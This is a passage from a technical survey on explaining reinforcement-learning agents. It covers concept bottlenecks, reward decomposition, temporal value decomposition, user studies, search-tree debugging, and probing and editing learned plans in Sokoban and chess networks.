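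Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose A is near and healthy, but the predictor scores "A is near" at 0.10 and a person corrects the score to 1. The action stage treats any score above 0.65 as "near and weak", so the agent attacks when it should move. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that interventions on leaky classifiers can reduce accuracy, because the correction contains only the information in the concept's name.

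Some agents discover their own concepts, which have numbers instead of names. *Prism* (2026) assigns each position in the game of Go to one such concept. Replacing the concept with another changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. An unchanged move is not necessarily a failure, since two concepts can lead to the same move. In another test, the agent played a random legal move whenever concept 16 was active (15.4% of positions), and its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. The drop shows that the agent's choices in those positions matter, but it does not show what concept 16 means.

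*Escaping Local Views* (2026) fixed individual concepts at 0 or 1 throughout a team battle. The unmodified agents won every time. When one concept was fixed at 0, the agents won none of ten battles, and when it was fixed at 1, they won six. The concept clearly affects play, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because holding the concept constant also creates combinations that may never occur naturally.

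### When the list leaves something out

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) treat a concept list as a way of merging states, because the agent must act identically in any two states that produce the same list. In their example, four cells form a ring, and each turn spent in cell 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1. The agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but it may use only one concept.

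If the concept is "the cell's number is even", the agent stays in odd cells and leaves even ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, its average return is 9.5. If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", cells 1, 2 and 4 look the same to the agent. Its best policy is to keep moving until it reaches cell 3, so it leaves cell 1 even though staying there would earn a reward. Its average return is about 9.1.

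Raman and colleagues measure the damage by $\epsilon$, the largest difference in the Q-value of any action between two merged states. They show that the loss in return is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For the first concept, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the formula correctly guarantees no loss. For the second it is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in cell 1 and 8.1 in cell 2. The formula then gives an upper bound of 380 on the loss, although no policy can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is never above 0.9. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between lists than for predicting how much reward an incomplete list will lose. Lists chosen by their $\epsilon$-based method performed as well as or better than lists chosen by hand, but the method can only choose from the candidates it is given.

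Leaving out a useful fact also makes the predictor more likely to leak it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found more leakage with incomplete concept lists in 14 of 15 classes of model. An action stage too simple to combine the concepts properly increased leakage in seven of nine classes. These were supervised models, but the second result also matters for policies, because designers often keep the action stage simple to make it readable.

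Another response is to add a residual, a set of unnamed numbers that the action stage receives along with the concepts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) does this on the grounds that a complete list of concepts is unrealistic in reinforcement learning. The residual can improve performance, but it also lets information bypass the concepts, which can undermine corrections. If a person changes "far" to "near", the residual may still contain the evidence for "far".

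Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduce this conflict by learning how the concepts and the residual vary together, so that correcting a concept also updates the residual. For example, if a concept and a residual number each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, raising the concept by 1 raises the expected residual number by 0.8. They report better predictions with incomplete concept lists while corrections remained effective, but the residual still has no names a person could read.

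### Safety and efficiency in a navigating robot

A few named variables cannot easily hold all the information a robot needs to drive around obstacles. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) places two named variables, safety and efficiency, between the robot's laser scan and its movements. Together they form the robot's mode. Unlike the concepts in LICORICE, these variables have no correct labels for training.

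Their names come from their effect on the reward. During training, fuzzy rules, which can apply to a degree, convert the mode into weights for five parts of the reward, such as the penalties for turning and for getting too close to obstacles. The part of the network that sets the mode could then increase its reward just by switching off the penalties. To prevent this, Qin and Zhao train that part separately, using only the reward for the task itself.

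On one recorded route, the mode starts at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency. Safety rises to 0.76 close to the goal, where there are obstacles nearby. This matches how a person might drive, but the reward weights are used only in training, not to choose the robot's movements, so the mode explains a movement only if the action stage uses it.

Qin and Zhao's formula for the action includes a compressed version of the laser scan as well as the mode, so information about obstacles can bypass the mode. Their description of the network's inputs lists the mode, the target and a motion command, but not the scan. If that description is right, the mode has to carry all the obstacle information the robot needs. The reported values for safety and efficiency add up to 1, so the mode is effectively a single number. For the robot to steer around an obstacle, that number would have to encode which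 side the obstacle is on, which would be leakage.

One of their comparisons also raises doubts about how much the mode matters. In a narrow corridor, a robot that imitated a guide throughout training stayed in safety mode, although Qin and Zhao consider efficiency more suitable there. It still succeeded about as often as a robot that imitated the guide closely only at first. An experimenter could test the mode's influence by keeping the laser scan fixed, switching the mode from safety to efficiency, and checking whether the robot drives faster, but Qin and Zhao do not report such a test.

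## Splitting the value of a choice to show why it was preferred

Qin and Zhao's robot learned from a reward with five named parts, but the parts were not used after training. Reward decomposition keeps such parts separate in the values that a trained agent uses to choose. A record such as "attack, then A" lists what the agent chose at each step, and the separate values show what it stood to gain and lose by each choice.

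### Three parts and two choices

The reward in the two-enemy game already has three parts: +1 when A falls, +1 when B falls and −1 when the agent's own unit falls. In general, a designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts $c$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

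The agent learns one $Q_c$ for each part and picks the action with the highest total. On one board, its values might be:

| Part | Attack A | Move towards B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| B falls | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Own unit falls | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

The last column shows where the advantage of 0.30 comes from. Attacking A makes A fall sooner and is slightly safer, but it delays B's fall. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues display these differences as a bar chart with one bar for each part in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

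The parts determine the action here because the agent chooses only by comparing totals. If an experimenter lowered the first difference from 0.40 to 0.05, the total would become −0.05 and the agent would move towards B. The split doesn't show how the network arrived at a value such as 0.90. An agent trained with PPO, however, uses value estimates only to learn, so splitting them would give reasons that accompany the action but don't produce it.

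### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Three reward parts are easy to read at once, but Juozapaitis and colleagues cite an agent for the game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the advantages needed to justify a choice and the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary.

Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the two actions in part $c$. The first step is to add up everything that counts against the preferred action:

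$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this total:

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

We find it by adding the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. In the table, $d$ is 0.20, so the advantage of 0.40 from A's fall is enough by itself. The explanation leaves out the extra safety, which is a real advantage but isn't needed to exceed $d$.

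The negative half shows why every advantage in the first set is needed. Removing the smallest of them leaves

$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c$$

and $\text{MSX}^-$ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds $v$. In the table, removing the only advantage leaves $v=0$, so the one disadvantage is enough. The agent attacks A because the gain from A's fall outweighs the loss from B's later fall.

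The second half matters more when there are more parts. Suppose five parts have differences of +0.50, +0.30, +0.10, −0.55 and −0.05. The disadvantages add up to 0.60, so the explanation needs the two largest advantages, which add up to 0.80. Without the smaller of these, only 0.50 would remain. The disadvantage of 0.55 exceeds that by itself, so it is the only disadvantage the explanation includes. The explanation therefore has three reasons instead of five, and it is still enough to establish the preference because the two advantages outweigh all the disadvantages, including the omitted one.

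The explanation depends on how the designer splits the reward. If the designer of the two-enemy game merged the first two parts into "enemies fall", the differences would be +0.20 for enemies and +0.10 for safety. The agent, its total values and its action would stay the same, but attacking A would look better in every respect, and the explanation would no longer show the trade-off between the two enemies.

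### Which future the values describe

A Q-value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so calculating each part requires an assumption about the agent's future behaviour. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, calculates each part as if the agent will do whatever is best for that part alone, so the assumptions behind different parts can conflict.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. In the cell below the treasure, the HRA agent pushed against a wall until time ran out. Moving up would have earned 15 and ended the episode. Pushing against the wall delayed the treasure by one turn, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it was still worth about 14.9. But the part of the value for gold was calculated as if the agent would then fetch the gold. If that part was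 worth 9, pushing against the wall totalled 23.9, more than moving up. The comparison was the same on every turn, so the agent never collected the treasure or the gold.

The remedy, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call drQ, is to find the next action with the highest total and use it to update every part:

$$a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)-Q_c(s,a)\bigr)$$

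Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in a table, this method converges to the best policy and to the correct value of each part under that policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld the neural-network version learned part values very close to the exact ones, while HRA's were far off.

A third method, based on the SARSA algorithm, updates each part using the action the agent actually takes next. During training, some of those actions are random because the agent is exploring, so the values describe an agent that occasionally acts at random, even if the finished agent never does.

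HRA's values can be poor forecasts and still be the true reason for an action. The agent in Cliffworld pushed against the wall because its value for gold was inflated. Split values can therefore help a developer find faults. In LunarLander, an HRA agent let its craft crash, and the split values showed that it valued doing nothing because this avoided the penalties for fuel and speed. Some of its estimates were large and positive for parts that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these estimates to the training algorithm, which had produced small errors early on and then amplified them. The agents trained with the other two methods landed safely, but their choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to guide learning, such as a reward for being near the landing pad, and hardly at all on the reward for landing without a crash.

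### Splitting a value by time

A Q-value also doesn't show when rewards are expected to arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly upward to a treasure chest worth 4 points or downward past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down.

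Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list. The list has one entry for each of the next $N$ steps and a last entry for everything later:

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i\ge N}\gamma^iR_{t+i}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value. Flying up gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) and flying down gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81). Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

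To learn the list, the agent takes the list for the next state, multiplies it by $\gamma$, moves every entry back one place and puts the reward it just received at the front. It then adds the last two entries together. After one step down, the drone's list is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0). Multiplying this by 0.95, shifting it and putting the first step's reward of 0 at the front gives the earlier list for flying down. Training on the total alone did not work, as one would expect, since many different lists have the same total.

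Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman to produce these lists. The retrained agents scored close to or slightly above the originals, and training was about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the expected rewards peaked every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. The peaks were sharp at first but later spread over several steps, because the agent's predictions are less certain further ahead.

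The lists are especially useful for comparing two actions. In Seaquest, firing immediately brought an early peak, while waiting brought a similar peak slightly later, after which the two lists were almost the same. The choice affected when the reward would come but made little difference in the long run. The bars of an ordinary reward decomposition would not distinguish this difference in timing from a lasting advantage of the same size.

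Ruggeri's Temporal Policy Decomposition leaves the agent as it is and trains separate predictors alongside it. A user names an outcome $o$, and the predictors estimate its expected value $h$ steps after the action:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\bigr]$$

If $o$ is the reward, adding up $\gamma^hO_h^\pi$ over all future steps gives the Q-value. If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability of that event at step $h$. The predictors first learn the total outcome up to each step, and subtracting one total from the next gives the outcome at a single step. Predictions have to stop at some horizon $H$, and for outcomes between −1 and 1, the discounted sum they leave out is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in size, or about 0.05 for 50 steps with $\gamma=0.9$.

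Ruggeri tested this on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them before running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic makes one move in ten fail. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of collecting the passenger after four or five steps and delivering them after nine or ten. With 9 units, refuelling became likely first, and the passenger had to wait until about step 18. Comparing the two sets of predictions shows that the taxi's strategy changes between 10 and 9 units of fuel, which could not be seen from its next move alone.

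In another state, the policy chose to drive south. The predictors estimated a probability of about 0.5 that the taxi would run out of fuel at step 6 on this route. If it had driven east, the taxi would have refueled first, but that route had a comparable risk later and took longer, so its expected return was lower. Someone who saw only the 0.5 probability might have thought driving south was reckless.

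The predictions were accurate on average. The largest errors in the probability of an event were between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the policy chose, but reached 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The comparison is therefore least reliable for the actions the taxi rejected, which are the ones a reader needs to understand why it did not go another way. The taxi's policy never uses the predictors, which forecast what follows from its choice, whereas the agents that Towers and colleagues retrained choose by adding up their lists.

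### The same bars under different subgoals

Bars for a single action can be ambiguous even when every value is correct. For example, suppose an agent in the middle of a square arena has to visit one location on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle is near the route to the left. The reward has two parts, one for navigation and one for keeping away from the obstacle.

When a trained agent was about to step right, its bars for the obstacle were very small. This could mean that the agent would continue right, where there is no obstacle, or that it would turn back after one step and drive left without regard for the obstacle. Changing the agent's input to record that it had already visited the right-hand location made the obstacle bars noticeably larger, although neither the agent nor the obstacle had moved.

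A two-level agent of the kind described earlier removes some of this ambiguity. The higher level picks a point in the arena as the subgoal $g$, and the lower level receives it along with the state. Each part of the lower level's value, $Q_c(s,a;g)$, then depends on the subgoal, and the reader sees the subgoal together with the bars.

In the arena, the bar for the obstacle under "step right" was ten times larger when the subgoal was on the far side of the obstacle than when it was in open space. The step led to the same place in both cases, so the difference came from the rest of the journey. The agent stepped down to keep clear of the obstacle when the subgoal was beyond it, and stepped right when the subgoal was in open space. Someone who compared the two bars without knowing the subgoals could wrongly conclude that the agent had misjudged the distance to the obstacle.

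The bars explain only how the agent pursues the subgoal. In this experiment, the higher level learned from a single undivided reward, so nothing showed why it had picked that subgoal. The designer could split the higher level's reward too, but would need to name parts that make sense for choosing destinations.

A small bar is also ambiguous, even when the subgoal is known. The agent may have learned to steer around the obstacle so well that it expects no penalty, or it may not yet have learned that the obstacle is harmful. Long after the agent's success rate had reached almost 100%, the values in this experiment were still changing considerably. A developer who stopped training as soon as the agent performed well could have obtained quite different bars for the same behaviour.

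### What people learned from the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) compared people who saw explanations with a group who saw none, which the study of the MsPacman tree did not do. The study recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw bars for six types of reward, a third saw saliency maps (a visual form of feature attribution), and a fourth saw both bars and maps.

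At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.005).

People can evidently describe an agent's priorities better without getting better at predicting what it will do next. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while those without explanations relied on simple rules that happened to be right, such as attacking the weakest enemy. At another decision point,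 everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly.

Eight participants, all from groups that saw the bars, noticed that the agent assigned large penalties for harming its allies even to actions that attacked enemies, although it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with the SARSA method, so its values still reflected the random attacks on allies that it had made while exploring. The bars accurately showed the values behind each choice, but those values did not match how the agent would behave later.

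Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify what an agent valued. They trained several agents for a highway driving task and for Pacman, each with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For every pair of reward parts, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

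Half of the groups saw reward bars. The researchers also varied whether people saw typical moments of play or moments where the agent's choice made a large difference to its return. The bars significantly improved the share of correct answers in both studies (p < 0.02 for the highway and p < 0.001 for Pacman). Showing moments of the second kind helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars.

This is good evidence that people can read the bars, but, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the bars unusually well. Participants had to rank reward parts, and the bars display the value of each part. The groups also differed in format, with still images for those with bars and short videos for those without. In the highway study, people with bars gave better answers but were no more confident or satisfied.

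Septon and colleagues are partly right that the bars, unlike saliency maps, reflect the agent's true decision-making. The bars did determine the agents' choices, but because the agents used HRA, each bar was calculated as if the agent would go on to pursue that part of the reward alone. Participants could therefore correctly learn which part counted most and still misjudge how much reward the agent would go on to earn.

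In a harder test, users identify an agent's goal from an explanation that doesn't list the candidates. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes training agents on several reward functions in one environment, so that the correct answer is always known. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gave 100 people a task of this kind, in which guessing would be right 25% of the time. Explanations of the agent's future were significantly more effective than two existing methods. These explanations included videos of similar past decisions as well as language-model summaries of the expected rewards at each step, so the overall result does not show how much splitting the value by time contributed.

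### Reasons belong to whole actions

Splitting the value of a choice gives reasons that add up to a total, but it doesn't arrange them into a sequence of steps. Attaching a set of bars to each sub-decision can therefore mislead, because the bars may not describe that sub-decision.

Suppose that the total values of attacking B and moving towards A are 0.70 and 0.75, while attacking A and moving towards B keep their values of 1.10 and 0.80. Majeed and Hutter's result implies that a half-finished choice is worth as much as the best action it can still lead to, apart from a small discount. If the agent picks the action type first, "attack" takes its value from attacking A and "move" from moving towards B. The differences in the table then explain why the agent chose to attack. If it picks the target first, "A" takes its value from attacking A and "B" from moving towards B, so the same three differences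 explain why it chose A.

The reasons have not changed, because they compare two complete actions. But a reader would take them as a case for attacking if given the first record, and for dealing with A if given the second.

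## Sub-decisions in agents that plan ahead

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not the events it expects along the way. Some agents plan ahead by predicting the states that different actions would lead to, estimating how good those states are, and taking the action with the best prospects. Each prediction or estimate is a sub-decision that a person can check. If an agent predicts that its health will rise during a fight in which nothing can heal it, the prediction is wrong even if the action is a good one.

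Some of these agents make their predictions with a search procedure written by a programmer. In others, a neural network seems to form plans without such a procedure, so researchers have to find the plan among the network's internal numbers and test whether it affects the action.

### The learned parts of a search

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent for Tug of War, a two-player game they built with the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players can buy buildings that produce soldiers, which march down the lane and attack automatically. A player wins by destroying either enemy base.

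Before each of these rounds, the agent builds a search tree from three learned parts:

- The action ranker scores the purchases the agent could make, sometimes tens of thousands, and keeps the most promising.
- The transition model predicts the state at the next round, given the current state and both players' purchases.
- The value function estimates the probability of winning from each state where the search stops.

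The agent searches two rounds ahead. It considers 20 purchases of its own and 10 by the opponent in the first round, then 5 and 3 in the second, so the tree has up to $20 \times 10 \times 5 \times 3 = 3{,}000$ end states. The agent then uses minimax to pick the action with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent will always do what is worst for the agent.

The agent has no other way of choosing, so the tree shows how it reached its decision. The tree doesn't show why each part produced its output, because the parts are neural networks. The same network produces the ranking and the values, so one mistake in it can affect both which branches the tree contains and how the agent compares them.

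### A wrong prediction and the right action

When a decision tree serves as a policy, the agent follows one path, and the other branches don't affect its action. A search compares many branches, so a mistake in any of them could change the action, though most mistakes don't.

Suppose the agent in the two-enemy game has a health of 0.5, which can never rise. It searches two steps ahead, first its own action and then the enemies' reply:

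| Agent's action | Enemies' reply | Predicted health | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Advance | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Attack A | Retreat | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Move towards B | Advance | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Move towards B | Retreat | 0.7 | 0.90 |

The last prediction is impossible. If the enemies retreat, the agent's health should stay at 0.5, and the chance of winning should be 0.75 instead of 0.90.

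The worst outcome of attacking A is 0.70, and the worst outcome of moving towards B is 0.45, so the agent attacks A. Correcting the last row doesn't change this, because the smaller of 0.45 and 0.75 is still 0.45. The agent makes the right choice even though its tree contains a state that could never occur.

The same kind of mistake in the row above would change the agent's action. If the agent wrongly expected a health of 0.7 and a 0.90 chance of winning after it moved towards B and the opponent advanced, its lowest estimated chance of winning after that move would be 0.75, even with the last row corrected. The agent would then move towards B, although its real chance of winning against the opponent's best reply is 0.45.

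An experimenter can test whether a wrong prediction matters by correcting it and running the search again. If the action stays the same, the agent may still have used the prediction in its comparison, but the prediction did not determine which action it chose.

### What the developers found

In the study by Lam and colleagues, three developers and two designers of the system spent about four hours looking for flaws. They started with 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, because all the options had similar estimated chances of winning. They therefore focused on moments just before the estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and on moments when it varied widely between actions.

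They found several mistakes in the transition model. It predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. It also predicted that the opponent would have two units called immortals, although the opponent had no building that could produce them. In two branches of another tree, neither player bought anything for the bottom lane, yet the model predicted a different number of soldiers there in each branch.

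The value function also made mistakes. Two almost identical sequences of purchases led to almost identical states, but the function predicted victory through the top lane in one and through the bottom lane in the other. In another case, the agent's base had about zero health, which should have ended the game. But the search continued for another round, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from an impossible state. Lam and colleagues note that this may be a fault in the search procedure, which should have treated the base as destroyed.

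None of the flaws they describe are in the action ranker. Ranker flaws are harder to find this way, because a purchase that the ranker discards has no branch to inspect.

Checking individual predictions often lets a person turn a mistake into a general test. The group wrote a script to look for predictions of rising base health in six lost games, and found them shortly before the defeat in four. The mistake was therefore common in those games, but it may not have caused the losses. As in the two-enemy example, the agent might have chosen the same actions with correct predictions.

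The five participants had built the system themselves, and no comparison group looked for flaws without the tree, so the study doesn't establish how useful the tree would be to other people. The tree was readable only because its states were made up of quantities such as base health and the number of soldiers. Lam and colleagues point out that some agents search over learned internal states with no fixed meaning. A tree for such an agent would contain lists of unlabelled numbers.

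### Reading a plan with a probe

The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues has no search procedure and no separate model of the game. They read its plan with probes, small linear classifiers that examine one square at a time. The probe for box moves has five possible answers (up, down, left, right, or never if no box will leave the square) and gives each one a score:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

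Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for the square, and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights for answer $k$. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights in total, it is too simple to do much planning of its own. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares to its input hardly improved its predictions, so each part of the plan is stored at the square it concerns.

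Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same type of network and tested similar probes on hard levels. The probe correctly predicted, 50 steps in advance, at least 90% of the box moves the agent made. Its F1 score, which also penalizes predictions of moves that never happened, was 86.4 out of 100.

### Editing the plan

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the network's internal numbers. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent in the two-enemy game attacks A whenever A is weak. A probe that reads A's health from anywhere in the network can predict the attack, even if the network computes the attack from a different copy of that number.

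Bush and colleagues tested for use by adding a probe's weights to the network's numbers:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

For example, suppose a square has only two numbers, $g=(0.2, 0.9)$, and the probe's weights are $(2,-1)$ for "right" and $(-1,1)$ for "never". The scores are −0.5 for "right" and 0.7 for "never", so the probe predicts that no box will leave the square. Adding the weights for "right" to $g$ gives $g'=(2.2,-0.1)$. The scores become 4.5 and −2.3, and the probe now predicts a push to the right. The edit was designed to raise the score for "right", so the test is whether the agent's behaviour changes as well as the probe's prediction.

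One experiment used levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each edit added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels when the choice concerned the agent's own route, and in 56.2% to 80.6% when it concerned the route of a box. Edits with random weights of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels on average.

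Taufeeque and colleagues used a more demanding test. They edited single squares at many points in ordinary hard levels, making the smallest change that would raise the chosen score to a fixed value. They also tested probes for other parts of the plan:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
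| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could predict the next box fairly well, but editing that prediction rarely changed the action. An explanation based on this probe would often be right about what the agent was going to do without identifying a cause.

Edits to a box's direction often failed when they would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing the box against a wall it had to leave again. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without making the level unsolvable. They suggest that editing one square also leaves contradictory information about the plan at the other squares.

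The two studies seem to conflict on the agent's own direction. Editing the network's information about it worked almost every time for Bush and colleagues but rarely for Taufeeque and colleagues. A finding in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) likely explains the difference. This information affects the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built to test it, the agent was walking to the boxes, so the information would have affected its actions.

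The 2025 study also found that the weak effects were partly due to the probes. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number for every square, and the study found that 59 of them store parts of the planned paths. For instance, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe under the same generous way of counting. The probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so editing along its weights was less effective. An edit can therefore fail because the probe found the wrong numbers, even if the network uses the information.

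### Plans that grow from both ends

A list such as "push the box down, then right" gives the order in which the agent will carry out its plan. The network may have formed the plan in a different order, or formed several parts at once.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the Sokoban network plans. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets, then extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a piece runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps. If two directions are active at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

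In one level, a box could reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network represented both at first, but the route that began with "down" was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within the first few moves. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

The network had already marked the end of the route when it chose to push the box down, though an explanation of this choice as a sequence of steps would probably begin with that push. It chose "down" because of a small bias in its weights, not because that route was better. It also doesn't seem to compare route lengths. It usually picks the shorter route because the pieces growing from the two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take a longer one.

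The general formula for a decomposition allows a parallel process like this one. The same probabilities can be broken down in any order, as with the action type and the target. A list of steps can therefore describe the finished plan correctly but misrepresent how the network produced it.

The plan also depends on when a researcher reads it. Bush and colleagues describe cases in which the network first planned an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When they made the agent wait for five turns, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the plan came closer to what the agent eventually did. A series of snapshots would therefore record the plan more accurately than a single list.

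Some moves are not part of the agent's plan. In the 2024 study, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. During the circles, the plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other episodes. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Walking in circles evidently gives the agent time to improve its plan, but the planned path does not show this reason.

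The 2024 study found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or could choose between them. The competing routes found in 2025 show that it does both, at least for parts of a plan. This still differs from the search in Tug of War, where the agent predicts complete states and gives each final state a value.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single forward pass. They asked whether the network looks ahead to its own next move after the opponent's reply, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

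Their probe scores each square $y$ as a possible destination for the third move:

$$\text{score}(y)=h_y^\top M\,h_{t_1}$$

Here $h_y$ is the network's list of numbers for square $y$, $h_{t_1}$ is its list for the square where the first move lands, and $M$ is a table of learned weights. The full formula also adds a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

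To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly changed position, such as one with a piece removed, and copied its numbers for one square into a run on the original position. Copying the numbers for the third move's destination in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would take its probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the board in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, which would take the probability from 50% to about 37%.

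They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, so the network uses a later move to help choose an earlier one. The connection's strength in any position is a single number. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that number to zero reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

These results come from positions where look-ahead was especially likely. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, and they followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, considers several lines of play, and looks ahead in ways that vary greatly with the position.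 The three-move sequence is therefore only part of what the network considers.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A plan can affect the network's output without determining the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the winning move, but running the full network gave another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

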